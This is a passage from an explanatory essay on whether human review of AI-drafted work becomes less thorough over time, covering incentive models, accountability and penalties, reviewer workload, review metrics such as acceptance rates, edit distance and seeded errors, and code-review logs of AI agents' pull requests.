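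A more serious difficulty is that reviewers may take longer to find errors as errors become rarer, which *Flow-by-Flow* argues can make very accurate output more expensive to verify. In Lijo's model, this slower detection would often justify even less checking. If the average time to find an error doubled to 10 minutes, the best checking time at a 2% error rate would fall from 4.3 minutes to 1.7. Checking less makes sense for a single draft, but by the same reasoning a firm could let its reviewers' attention deteriorate and then cite their poor performance as a reason to stop reviewing.

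Checking also keeps reviewers in practice, a benefit that is missed when the value of checking is calculated one draft at a time. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff work alongside an automated checker. In their illustration, the best checker raises the catch rate from 86.8% to 99.3% while it is working, so the organisation drops routine practice. When that checker first fails, staff catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at the organisation with the weakest checker. As real-world evidence, they cite a colonoscopy study in which doctors began using AI to help detect growths. In procedures done without AI, the share in which doctors found a growth then fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in effort or in the mix of patients could also explain the fall.

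The assumption most likely to fail in an office is that the reviewer bears the loss from an uncaught error. Suppose the firm and its client lose ten hours in total to each such error, but the manager loses only one. The manager's break-even error rate is then 10%, so when the AI errs in 10% of drafts, the manager gains nothing by checking. If the manager stops, the expected loss to everyone rises from 18 minutes a draft to 60, even though the manager is alert and knows the true error rate.

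Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse this conflict mathematically. They assume that workers and institutions have different gains and losses from the same task, and find that a tiny difference in a worker's ability to detect errors can abruptly change whether the worker checks carefully or not at all. A more accurate AI tool makes some workers' output less valuable to the institution, because they respond by delegating too much.

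A firm could try to fix this by paying reviewers for correct work, but that gets more expensive as AI improves. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this problem the "human-AI contracting paradox". If the AI's error rate falls from one draft in ten to one in a thousand, careful review can change the result only a hundredth as often, so a bonus for correct work has to be about a hundred times larger to motivate the same effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the necessary pay grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. The paper proposes paying a bonus for catching planted errors instead, because the firm controls how often those appear.

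The paradox does no harm when the AI errs less often than the break-even rate, because checking would then cost the firm more than it saves. It matters when errors are rare but ruinous, because the firm then needs careful review even of a very accurate tool, while each reviewer can expect to skip the review for years without being caught.

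## The view that accountability keeps review real

On this view, review stays thorough where a named person is held responsible for errors and has enough time to look for them. Even a reviewer who could skip checks unnoticed for years may still do them if the eventual punishment would be severe enough.

Courts, professional bodies and audit regulators work on this assumption. Courts sanction lawyers who file invented citations, whichever tool produced them. Since 2017, the PCAOB, which regulates auditors in the United States, has required firms to name the partner in charge of each audit. It expects disclosure to make auditors more accountable and improve audits, according to *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*. When ICAEW, a professional body for accountants in England and Wales, asked a working party about a similar idea, the group was split, according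 to ICAEW's *Shareholder involvement*. Some members believed that partners who sign in their own names are likely to audit more diligently.

Some people who work with AI also give accountability as their reason for checking. The small-business workers in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* checked drafts because their field's standards or an outside party required it, not only because they distrusted AI. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), an engineer said, "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it", and found the work harder with AI than without it. These interviews report people's stated reasons for checking but don't measure how many errors they find.

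### Four stages of erosion

Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, offers a theory of why checking survives in some fields and not in others. It concerns work that depends on what a person has learned by staying with a problem for years. An editor, client or other evaluator will pay to find out whether a piece of work reflects such learning only if

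g × Δq ≥ c,

where g is how reliably an inspection can tell (from 0 to 1), Δq is how much more the deeply learned work is worth, and c is the cost of inspecting.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that deeply learned work is worth $2,000, quick AI work is worth $1,000, and an inspection costs $150. If g is 0.5, the inspection is worth $500 and the evaluator pays for it. If AI work comes to look so similar that g falls to 0.1, the inspection is worth only $100 and the evaluator stops. Everyone then earns the average value of the pool, which is $1,500 if half the work is of each kind. An expert whose work costs $1,600 to produce leaves, the average falls, and more experts leave, a process Cao calls "value collapse".

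Cao sorts fields into four stages by how far this process has gone:

| Stage | Field | Cao's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checking intact | Clinical medicine | Doctors still review AI-written discharge summaries and emergency notes, because patients' safety is at stake |
| Sanctions maintain checking | Law | Courts have punished lawyers for fabricated citations, and a judge has required lawyers to certify their use of AI |
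| Volume overwhelms checking | Academic publishing, software security | Reviewers missed fabricated citations, and AI-written reports flooded a security project |
| Rewards ignore the source | Content platforms | YouTube and Spotify label AI content but do not demote it for being AI-made |

The volume stage has the most concrete evidence. Papers that test one simple association in a large US health survey appeared at a steady rate for nearly a decade, then increased about 47-fold around the time language models became widely available. At least 50 of 300 examined submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, contained fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers per paper had missed. At cURL, an open-source software project that pays for reports of security flaws, about a fifth of the reports in 2025 were AI-generated. Only about 5% of all reports were valid, and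 the maintainer considered ending the payments.

The evidence for medicine and law is weaker. The medical studies show that clinicians have a place in the workflow, but provide little evidence of how closely they review AI output. Cao states that lawyers now check AI-written briefs before filing, but supports this with only one sanctions ruling and one judge's standing order, both from 2023. These show that penalties exist, but not that lawyers responded to them. The theory also concerns distinguishing expert work from AI work, whereas a manager reviewing a memo knows that AI wrote it and wants to find the errors. The condition for inspecting is similar in both cases, but missed errors alone don't imply that experts will leave the market.

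The stages also don't isolate the effect of penalties. Academic reviewers are usually anonymous and unpaid, so they face little punishment for missing a fake citation and have no paid time to look for one. Either could explain why they missed so many. Cao warns that checking in medicine and law may weaken if AI takes over the junior work that teaches people to judge. Employment of early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI has already fallen by 16% relative to other workers.

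### What a penalty is worth to the reviewer

A simple calculation shows how a penalty could sustain checking, and why it might stop doing so. Suppose a check takes $150 of the reviewer's time and catches 90% of defects. Someone later discovers half of the errors that escape, and the reviewer then pays a $5,000 penalty. If 10% of drafts are defective, the check saves the reviewer an average of

0.10 × 0.90 × 0.50 × $5,000 = $225.

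That saving exceeds the $150 cost of checking, so the reviewer checks. If a better AI tool reduces the defect rate to 2%, the same check saves only $45, and the reviewer loses $105 by checking.

| Drafts with a defect | Value of a check to the reviewer | Gain after the $150 cost | Penalty that would justify the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $225 | $75 | $3,333 |
| 5% | $112.50 | −$37.50 | $6,667 |
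| 2% | $45 | −$105 | $16,667 |
| 0.1% | $2.25 | −$147.75 | $333,333 |

A fixed penalty therefore deters less as AI improves. With these numbers, the reviewer stops checking once fewer than 6.7% of drafts are defective. At a 2% defect rate, better detection of escaped errors would not make the reviewer start checking again, because even certain discovery would raise the value of a check to only $90.

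Whether the reviewer is right to stop checking depends on how much harm the errors do. The expected penalty for each escaped error is $2,500. If each error does $2,500 of harm to the firm and its client, the reviewer stops at the right point. But if it does $20,000 of harm, a check at a 2% defect rate saves $360 overall, and the reviewer still skips it. To correct this, the penalty has to equal the harm divided by the chance of discovery, which is $40,000 here.

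The penalty in the last column has to grow for the same reason as the accuracy-based pay that Yin and colleagues analysed. Planting errors avoids this problem, but checking only a random sample of outputs doesn't, because the sample also contains few AI errors. If a firm plants an error in 5% of drafts, a bonus of $3,333 for each one caught would cover the $150 cost of each check even if the AI made no errors of its own.

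Real penalties can vary, and some are large. A lawyer who files a fake citation may lose clients or face a malpractice claim, and someone who fears for their career may keep checking even when errors are very rare. But many penalties are less certain than in the example. If the retailer's new shops fail after three years, few people will trace the failure to one assumption in a memo. If the chance of discovery were 10% instead of 50%, the check would be worth only $45 even with a tenth of drafts defective. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly concludes that companies deploying AI check too little whenever liability is imperfect, and hardly at all when it is weak or the harm is delayed and spread over many people.

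### Whether accountability changes behaviour

Auditing provides evidence about personal accountability that predates AI drafting. *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality* reports that large audit firms told regulators naming the partner should change nothing, because audits are team efforts and partners already face internal controls and inspections. By then the UK already required partners to sign audit reports in their own names, but studies of the results conflict. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found that audit quality improved, with companies making fewer unusual accounting adjustments and becoming less likely to land just above an earnings target. *The facade of accountability* compared UK companies with those in four European markets that had adopted signatures earlier, and found that UK companies manipulated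 their earnings more after the change. It interprets the signature as a symbol that made audits look more accountable than they were. Both studies infer audit quality from companies' accounts and did not observe what auditors checked.

Experiments on automation are just as mixed. In flight simulations from 2000, people whom experimenters held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

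In *Check the box!* (2023), participants chose job applicants with an AI dashboard. Those who learned that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more, but those who learned that they were responsible for the decision did not. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) may help explain this. It defines responsibility as an obligation and accountability as being ready to explain one's actions to someone. Assigning responsibility in a job description creates the obligation but doesn't lead anyone to expect questions about their decisions.

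Wilkins also describes a review of earlier research which found that accountability usually helps most when people know about it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks. Neither condition is guaranteed at the advisory firm. If the manager knows that the partner wants the retailer to expand, she may prepare to answer to the partner by building a defence of the two shops instead of checking the evidence for them.

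Money doesn't have a consistent effect either. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon-emission figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. A bonus for accuracy did not reliably improve their work. When participants had to correct each error they flagged, they accepted more wrong figures. This matters for accountability at work, where the person who finds an error usually has to fix it.

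Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show why the target of a bonus matters. In their model, a person accepts the AI's answer without working out their own if

P(AI correct) ≥ P(person correct) − effort cost / (reward + penalty).

If the effort costs $150 and the reward and penalty add up to $5,000, a person who would be right 97% of the time working alone accepts an AI answer that is only 94% likely to be right. Higher stakes narrow this gap but never close it while effort costs anything. The researchers then paid 180 people to classify distorted images with AI advice. A bonus for solving any image independently led people to pursue it at the expense of accuracy. A bonus offered only where the AI was unsure reduced their reliance on wrong advice and improved the results.

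### Time to check

No penalty can make a reviewer do twenty hours of checking in a day. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists ways a human check can fail even with a person in place: the person may see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check the work, or lack the authority to stop it. An accountable reviewer in any of these positions will be blamed for errors they cannot prevent.

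In the staffing version of this view, employers cause rubber-stamping by raising output targets without budgeting time to review the extra work. In Open Forum's *Welcome to workslop!*, Tate and Yang quote a senior manager at a multinational who planned to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months but still needed to find out how AI could make that possible. They say overloaded reviewers sometimes have to "let it go". Some experts burn out and leave, and the junior colleagues who replace them may trust AI more and approve its work faster. This account is plausible but still needs measurement, since Tate and Yang base it on a panel discussion and conversations with organisations.

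Huang and colleagues include the same constraint in their model of delegation. When they limit a worker's time, the worker may be unable to check thoroughly even when doing so would be worthwhile, and instead delegates more or checks less.

The penalty example shows why an employer might allow this. Suppose each $150 check takes an hour, the manager has six hours a day for review, and 10% of drafts are defective. The manager can check every memo when the target is six a day, but if the firm raises it to 18, 12 go out unchecked. Checking those 12 would cost $1,800 in extra staff time and prevent $2,700 in expected penalties. A firm that pays the penalties itself should hire the extra reviewers, but a firm that can leave the penalties with the manager saves $1,800 by not hiring.

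Making the employer liable would fix this only if errors are fairly common. At a 2% defect rate, the twelve extra checks prevent just $540 in penalties, so even a liable firm would cut the review hours. *Flow-by-Flow* also warns that a firm that wants more reviewers may be unable to hire them fast enough.

### What each version predicts

If penalties keep review real, reviewers should check more carefully when they expect to lose more from a missed error. They should check more after a sanction becomes widely known, even if their tools and workload stay the same. They should also concentrate on errors that outsiders can easily find and trace to them. A lawyer would confirm that every cited case exists, because the other side will look it up, but might spend less time on whether each case supports the argument. And if penalties stay fixed, checking should decline as AI improves, because skipping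 a check becomes less likely to lead to a penalty.

Supporters of less checking predict that decline too, but they think checking should depend on the total harm an error does, whoever bears it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare two kinds of document with equal error rates and stakes, one whose mistakes surface within days and one whose mistakes take years to surface. If penalties drive checking, reviewers will neglect the second kind.

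If the staffing version is right, employers that use the same tool under the same penalties should get deeper review when they allow more hours per draft. Harsher penalties for an overloaded team should lead to late work, refusals to sign and resignations but barely improve the catch rate, while extra hours should improve the catch rate quickly. If reviewers have those hours and still don't open the sources, understaffing is not the main cause of shallow review.

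The hardest test for both versions would track, over many months, named reviewers who face real penalties and have ample time. People who believe review decays expect even these reviewers to catch fewer seeded errors over time, while the accountability view implies that their catch rate will hold. Most accountability experiments have been short, and Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

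## What acceptance rates, edit distance and time on document show

Firms rarely know what share of errors their reviewers catch, because they seldom record the errors that reviewers miss. Their software does record who approved a draft, what changed and how long the file was open. Many arguments about whether review is becoming less thorough rely on these records, although a careful reviewer and a careless one can produce the same data.

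### Acceptance and override rates

The *acceptance rate* is the share of AI outputs that reviewers approve or use, and the *override rate* is the share they reject or change. A sudden shift in either is a good reason to look more closely, but neither rate shows whether the reviewers were right.

Suppose the advisory firm's managers receive 1,000 memos, send back 20 that contain errors and approve the other 980. At least two very different situations fit that record:

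| | Good drafts, careful review | Poor drafts, careless review |
|---|---|---|
| Defective memos | 25 (2.5%) | 100 (10%) |
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% |
| Memos sent back | 20 | 20 |
| Memos approved | 980 | 980 |
| Escaped errors | 5 | 80 |

If managers never send back a sound memo, the acceptance rate is 1 − q × s, where q is the share of defective memos and s is the catch rate. The acceptance rate alone can't determine both q and s, even when tracked over time. Suppose it was 92% last year, when 10% of memos were defective and managers caught 80% of those. It would rise to 98% if the defect rate fell to 2.5% and managers stayed as careful as before, or if the defect rate stayed at 10% and the managers' catch rate fell to 20%.

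*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs from a New York health system to measure how often 75 health professionals used AI-drafted replies to patients. Use rose from 12% to 20% as operators refined the AI's prompts, so better drafts may explain the increase. The AI also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, so an unused draft had not necessarily been read and rejected.

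Overrides are more informative when somebody knows the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for inexperienced radiologists. An overall acceptance rate would have combined agreement with correct suggestions and agreement with wrong ones.

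*EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed set of measures for business AI, therefore includes a *false acceptance rate*, the share of defective outputs that reviewers accept. In the memo example, it is 20% in the first situation and 80% in the second. The firm has to find out which memos were defective to calculate it.

### Edit distance

*Edit distance* counts the changes between an AI draft and the final text. The best-known version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. *Translation edit rate*, a measure developed for machine translation, counts changes to words. It treats moving a phrase as one edit and divides the total by the number of words in the reference text, which can be the reviewer's corrected version.

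Suppose the retailer's memo includes the sentence "Rents in the capital rose by 4% last year", and the manager finds that they fell. Changing "rose" to "fell" replaces four characters, so the Levenshtein distance is 4. It also replaces one word out of nine, so the translation edit rate is 1/9, or 11%. If the manager had left the mistake alone and moved "last year" to the start of the sentence, the translation edit rate would also be 11%, ignoring capital letters. A word count that didn't recognise moves would record two deletions and two insertions, or 44%. On that count, the harmless change would score four times as high as the correction that reverses the sentence's meaning.

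AI medical scribes provide some of the best data on edits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot with 31 physicians. The vendor measured editing as the number of words inserted, replaced or deleted, divided by the length of the finished note. In the 960 notes with data, the median was 9%, and physicians left 15% of notes untouched. When physicians rated 356 notes for errors, they had no concerns about 68%. The two samples differ, but together they suggest that many edits concerned style or preference.

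A single total also doesn't show whether reviewers added or deleted text. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added 18,140 words to 248 AI notes and deleted only 2,274. They were mostly filling gaps, which is different work from removing false statements. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* makes the same criticism of text-similarity scores, which score the whole note without showing what content changed.

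Low edit distance is especially hard to interpret when the draft leaves something out. A reviewer may approve a memo without edits whether it is complete or ignores a coming rise in import duty.

Small edits don't necessarily mean shallow review either. In a pilot by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (January 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports for patients with chronic illnesses. They changed about 8% of the text but reported no significant saving in time over writing the reports themselves. The researchers attribute this to the physicians' responsibility for every statement, which meant they had to verify even the ones they left alone.

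This supports the general point but is a weaker measure of review. The 8% is the physicians' own estimate of how much they edited. For time, they rated the effort saved on a scale where 5 meant no change from writing by hand, and the average was 4.79. Nobody logged the minutes or planted errors to test the physicians' checks.

### Time on document

Time on document seems closer to review depth, but the phrase can refer to three things. *Queue time* runs from the arrival of a draft until the reviewer opens it. *Open time* is how long the draft stays on the screen. *Active time* is the part of open time that the reviewer spends reading, checking or editing. For example, a memo arrives at nine, and the manager opens it at two, reads it for six minutes and leaves it open during a call until three. Queue time is then five hours, open time is one hour and active time is six minutes.

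Turnaround time, which many systems record, is mostly waiting. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, emergency clinicians who used AI finished notes for discharged patients six hours earlier because they started sooner. Among 164 clinicians who wrote notes both with and without AI, active editing time didn't differ significantly, with medians of 19.2 and 18.4 minutes. In the code reviews that Yu and colleagues studied, turnaround instead lengthened from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while the number of comments fell, but the logs did not record active time.

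Measures of editing time can also miss time spent reading, because reading leaves no keystrokes. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) timed clinicians at a European health provider from their first edit to their last. This includes any interruption in between and leaves out reading before the first edit or after the last. The median was 93 seconds, but the mean was 226 because some clinicians left notes open for long periods. Editing on a phone took about twice as long as on a desktop computer, probably because of the smaller keyboard more than greater care.

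The main analysis excluded another 138,196 notes with no recorded edits. Clinicians may have read these closely and accepted them, transferred them unread, corrected them later in the medical record or discarded them. Among the edited notes, the median time was 84 seconds in a clinician's first two months and almost identical afterwards. This is evidence against a steady decline in editing effort, but clinicians could spend the same time fixing wording while catching fewer errors.

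People can also review better in less time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps people check whether a creditor's court papers meet the requirements for a judgment against a debtor who has not responded. With the tool, people checked most requirements 24–34% faster, and their average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points. They probably spent less time looking for the relevant passage.

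Reviewers' own estimates of how long they spent are a poor substitute for logged times. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that many clinicians felt AI drafts had lightened their work, although objective measurements of time saved were inconsistent.

### Sources opened and comments

A record of which sources the reviewer opened is more specific than time on document. If a memo has ten facts, each equally likely to be wrong and checkable only against its own source, a reviewer who opens three sources at random will catch at most 30% of the errors on average. The reviewer may open a source without reading it, so the count gives only an upper limit on the catch rate.

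Lijo's experiment on AI reviewers logged every lookup. Reviewers caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all with nine. They did better than chance with a single lookup because they tended to pick a suspicious figure. They most often caught figures taken from another company, which duplicated a figure elsewhere in the draft. An experienced manager may likewise know which of the ten facts looks odd, so checking three well-chosen sources can catch more errors than checking three random ones.

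Comments show what a reviewer noticed and chose to write down. An approval with no written comment, or *silent approval*, may follow a thorough check of a good draft or no check at all. Reviewers may also fix an error instead of commenting on it. A long list of comments about commas can make a shallow review look thorough, so researchers who count comments learn more if they also sort them by subject and seriousness.

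### Doctors and four seeded errors

Seeded errors measure the catch rate directly, because whoever planted them knows how many there were. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) with 20 practising primary-care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulated inbox and could edit them before sending. Four of the replies contained a serious error:

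- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

At least 65% of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors in the AI's drafts, and only five noticed that a draft had missed a diabetic emergency. Only one doctor corrected all four errors, so the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed its drafts were safe to use.

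According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, between 13 and 15 doctors failed to fix each error. Medical Economics reports that 35–45% of the doctors, or seven to nine people, sent each faulty draft without any edits. Between four and eight doctors therefore edited each faulty reply but left the error in, and anyone judging by an edit log would have counted them as engaged reviewers.

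The experiment provides only limited evidence about decay. The researchers suggested that the many sound drafts had made the doctors less vigilant, but a single session with one mix of drafts cannot test this. The experiment also had no comparison group writing replies without AI, and some doctors might have given outdated vaccination advice on their own. More than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. If people miss errors more often when they are rare, as in the baggage-screening experiments, doctors with a better tool might have caught an even smaller share.

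Scores for individual reviewers are also unreliable when they rest on only a few errors. If four errors are planted, a reviewer who catches half of all errors has a one-in-sixteen chance of finding all of them and the same chance of finding none. Lijo also warns that planted errors can overstate how well reviewers detect natural ones.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

The published summaries of the experiment do not report how often doctors made needless changes to the 14 sound drafts. Without that figure, the catch rate can't show how well the doctors distinguished good drafts from bad, because a reviewer who objects to everything would also catch every error.

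Signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to analyse radar watching, separates two things that affect the catch rate. *Sensitivity* is the ability to tell defective drafts from sound ones. The *threshold* is how much evidence a reviewer needs before objecting. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the standard formulas to people who check AI output:

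sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the catch rate, and F is the *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound items the reviewer objects to. The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

Dong, Lin and Lee measured both rates in *EduPanel* (2026). Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on ten qualities, then saw an AI judge's scores and rated their agreement with them. The researchers had introduced errors by changing some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The participants disagreed with 44% of these errors and 10% of the correct scores. By Peh and colleagues' formulas, their sensitivity was 1.13 and their threshold 0.72.

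The table compares that result with three hypothetical ones:

| Reviewers | Sensitivity | Threshold | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 1.13 | 0.72 | 44% | 10% |
| Equally able, slower to object | 1.13 | 1.49 | 18% | 2% |
| Equally able, quicker to object | 1.13 | 0 | 71% | 29% |
| Less able, same threshold | 0.50 | 0.72 | 32% | 17% |

Reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when they become more reluctant to object, and also when they become worse at telling good output from bad. The false alarm rate distinguishes the two cases, because it falls when reviewers are only more reluctant and rises when they judge less accurately but keep the same threshold for objecting.

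A higher threshold can be reasonable. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best one, which depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a needless objection wastes 20 minutes, a missed error costs 600 minutes and correct decisions cost nothing. A reviewer should object when the warning signs are at least

(share of sound drafts / share of defective drafts) × (20 / 600)

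times as likely in a defective draft as in a sound one. This comes to 0.3 when 10% of drafts are defective and 3.3 when 1% are. The reviewer of the better tool should therefore want eleven times as much evidence before objecting, and will catch a smaller share of errors without having become any less attentive.

Dong and colleagues' experiment also shows why edits can understate how many errors reviewers detect. The experts changed their own scores in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, barely more than the 17% for correct AI scores. But they had scored the videos before seeing the AI's opinion, so anyone who spotted a bad AI score could reject it by leaving their own unchanged. In ordinary draft review, the AI's text stands unless someone changes it, so a reviewer who does nothing accepts it.

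### Blind re-review

Seeded errors test reviewers on invented mistakes. To find out which real errors reviewers miss, a firm can have a second expert check a random sample of finished work without knowing what the first reviewer decided. Lijo recommends such a blind audit for any claim that AI saves time, covering work done both with and without AI.

If the advisory firm re-reviewed 100 of its 980 approved memos, it would expect to find about eight defective ones in the careless situation. In the careful situation, it would expect about one defective memo for every 200 re-reviewed, and 58% of 100-memo samples would contain none. The audit therefore distinguishes two situations that the acceptance rate could not. The firm should also check the 20 memos that managers sent back, in case some were sound.

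Comparing errors before and after review shows what the review achieved. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies keep similar records for random samples of AI-written research output. They would log what kind of human review each item received, how much AI helped with the review, what defects the item had and whether they were found during review or later. The paper rates this as difficult for some types of output, partly because people disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper.

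That difficulty applies to any second review. An auditor who catches 60% of defects would find about five of the eight bad memos, so the managers would look better than they are. Experts may also disagree, as the teachers in Dong and colleagues' study often did when they scored the videos independently. A wrong rent figure is much easier to audit than a doubtful recommendation.

### The smallest useful set

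To tell whether review has deteriorated or reviewers have adjusted reasonably, the firm needs to know how often the AI's drafts are wrong before review, how many of those errors reviewers catch, and how often they object to correct work. A blind audit measures all three by comparing the original and final versions of a random sample. When errors are rare, the firm also needs to plant errors of constant difficulty, because 200 drafts with a 2% defect rate contain only about four natural errors.

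It then has to compare the errors that reviewers miss with what those errors cost. In Lijo's example, catching 58% of faulty drafts is the right rate when the AI errs in 2% of drafts. If the AI errs in 10%, the same catch rate lets through about five times as many faulty drafts as the costs justify.

A log of which sources the manager opened helps explain why a catch rate is too low. If the missed errors are in sources the manager never opened, the manager is checking less, perhaps because they trust the AI too much or face a deadline. If the manager opened the right sources and still missed the errors, the problem is more likely attention or skill.

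### When the measure becomes a target

Each of these measures becomes less reliable once reviewers' pay or standing depends on it. A manager can leave a memo open over lunch to raise the time on document, click through ten links without reading them, or swap a few words so the draft looks edited. Speed targets are even riskier because, as Peh and colleagues note, someone who sends AI output unread always finishes first.

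When Meta set out to shorten code reviews, its engineers worried that a target for speed alone would encourage rubber-stamping, so they also tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change (Meta, 2022). *Tuning the Stochastic Machine* (2026) proposes pairing measures in a similar way for AI-assisted engineering. For example, a team would report the share of work that passes review first time alongside the seriousness of the errors that reviewers catch, so that it couldn't look better just by approving work without checking it properly. The paper notes that these pairs still need testing.

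Catch rates also need to be read alongside a second measure. If a firm rewards reviewers only for finding seeded errors, they have a reason to object to anything unusual, so Peh and colleagues also score false alarms. Even then, a reviewer could hand the check to another AI model. In their trials, a current model working alone corrected every error in the draft in all 15 runs where it also had the source. This might improve the memo, but the score would no longer measure how well the human reviews.

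Using these measures to monitor individual employees also raises a fairness problem. The scribe system that Sanmark and colleagues studied lets site managers monitor how often clinicians edit and transfer notes. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of unedited notes to detect changes in doctors' vigilance. Tracking that share across a clinic could give early warning that something has changed, but using it to rank doctors would be misleading. Average edits in Taylor and colleagues' pilot ranged from 2% of words for one physician to 69% for another, and the typical ear, nose and throat note needed four times as much editing as one from family practice. A doctor who leaves many notes unedited may be careless, or may see patients whose visits the AI summarises well. In either case, the doctor could avoid suspicion by rewording a sentence in every note.

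## Whether scrutiny falls over time in code review logs

Two large 2026 studies use code review logs to follow the same reviewers for months, one in public software projects and the other inside a company. In both, reviewers commented on a smaller share of the code by the end, but neither study measured how many errors the reviewers caught.

### Four hundred reviewers of AI code

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu and colleagues studied 11,429 reviews of pull requests that five AI coding agents submitted to popular GitHub projects between January and July 2025. The reviews came from the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. The researchers sorted the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience, from people's first reviews to their latest.

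| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Reviews with no verdict | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

These percentages are shares of reviews, not of pull requests. A reviewer who comments twice on a change and then approves it has made three reviews, one of them an approval. If the agent needs only one round of comments, the approval rate for that change rises from 33% to 50%, although the reviewer approves it either way. Some of the increase may therefore come from agents needing less correction.

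The typical reviewer also changed less than the table suggests. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change.

Yu and colleagues tested several other explanations for the rise in approvals of AI-written code. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller. Reviewers are also unlikely to have become more lenient in general, because their approval rate for human-written code from the same projects fell from 38% of reviews in January to 29% in June. The rate for AI-written code rose over the same period from 31% to ten points above the human rate. But teams may have started giving agents the easy jobs and keeping the hard ones for people, which would produce the same pattern.

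A further test compared the effects of a reviewer's experience and the calendar date. Experience accounted for nearly all of the trend, which is evidence against the idea that approvals rose just because companies released better agents. But each reviewer's experience increases as the date advances, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate. People who work with an agent for months may also learn to give it clearer instructions, which would improve the code they review.

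### Whether fewer comments mean habit

Yu and colleagues favour habituation mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code as deeply as before. In Lijo's model of optimal checking, however, a well-informed reviewer also checks less as errors become rarer, so both explanations predict fewer comments.

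A rise in approvals can also lower the average number of comments per review, if approvals carry fewer comments than other reviews. In the first tenth of reviews, 72.1% were not approvals. If approvals carried no comments at all, the other reviews must have averaged 1.40 comments each. At that rate, the last tenth, in which 57.6% were not approvals, would average 0.81 comments per review, close to the 0.79 that Yu and colleagues found. If approvals carried half as many comments as other reviews, the change in mix would explain a fall of only 8%, compared with the actual 22%. In either case, part of the fall in comments comes from the rise in approvals, so the two trends are not independent evidence that scrutiny fell.

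Two of the researchers and a third colleague later studied the same 400 reviewers. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined 10,104 comments and found that they had not become shorter or vaguer over time. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. The share that asked a question, proposed an action or included code was 73% at the start and 71% at the end, with no significant trend. This weakens the case for a general loss of attention. It doesn't rule out reviewers who skim most changes and read a few properly, because the comments they still write would look the same.

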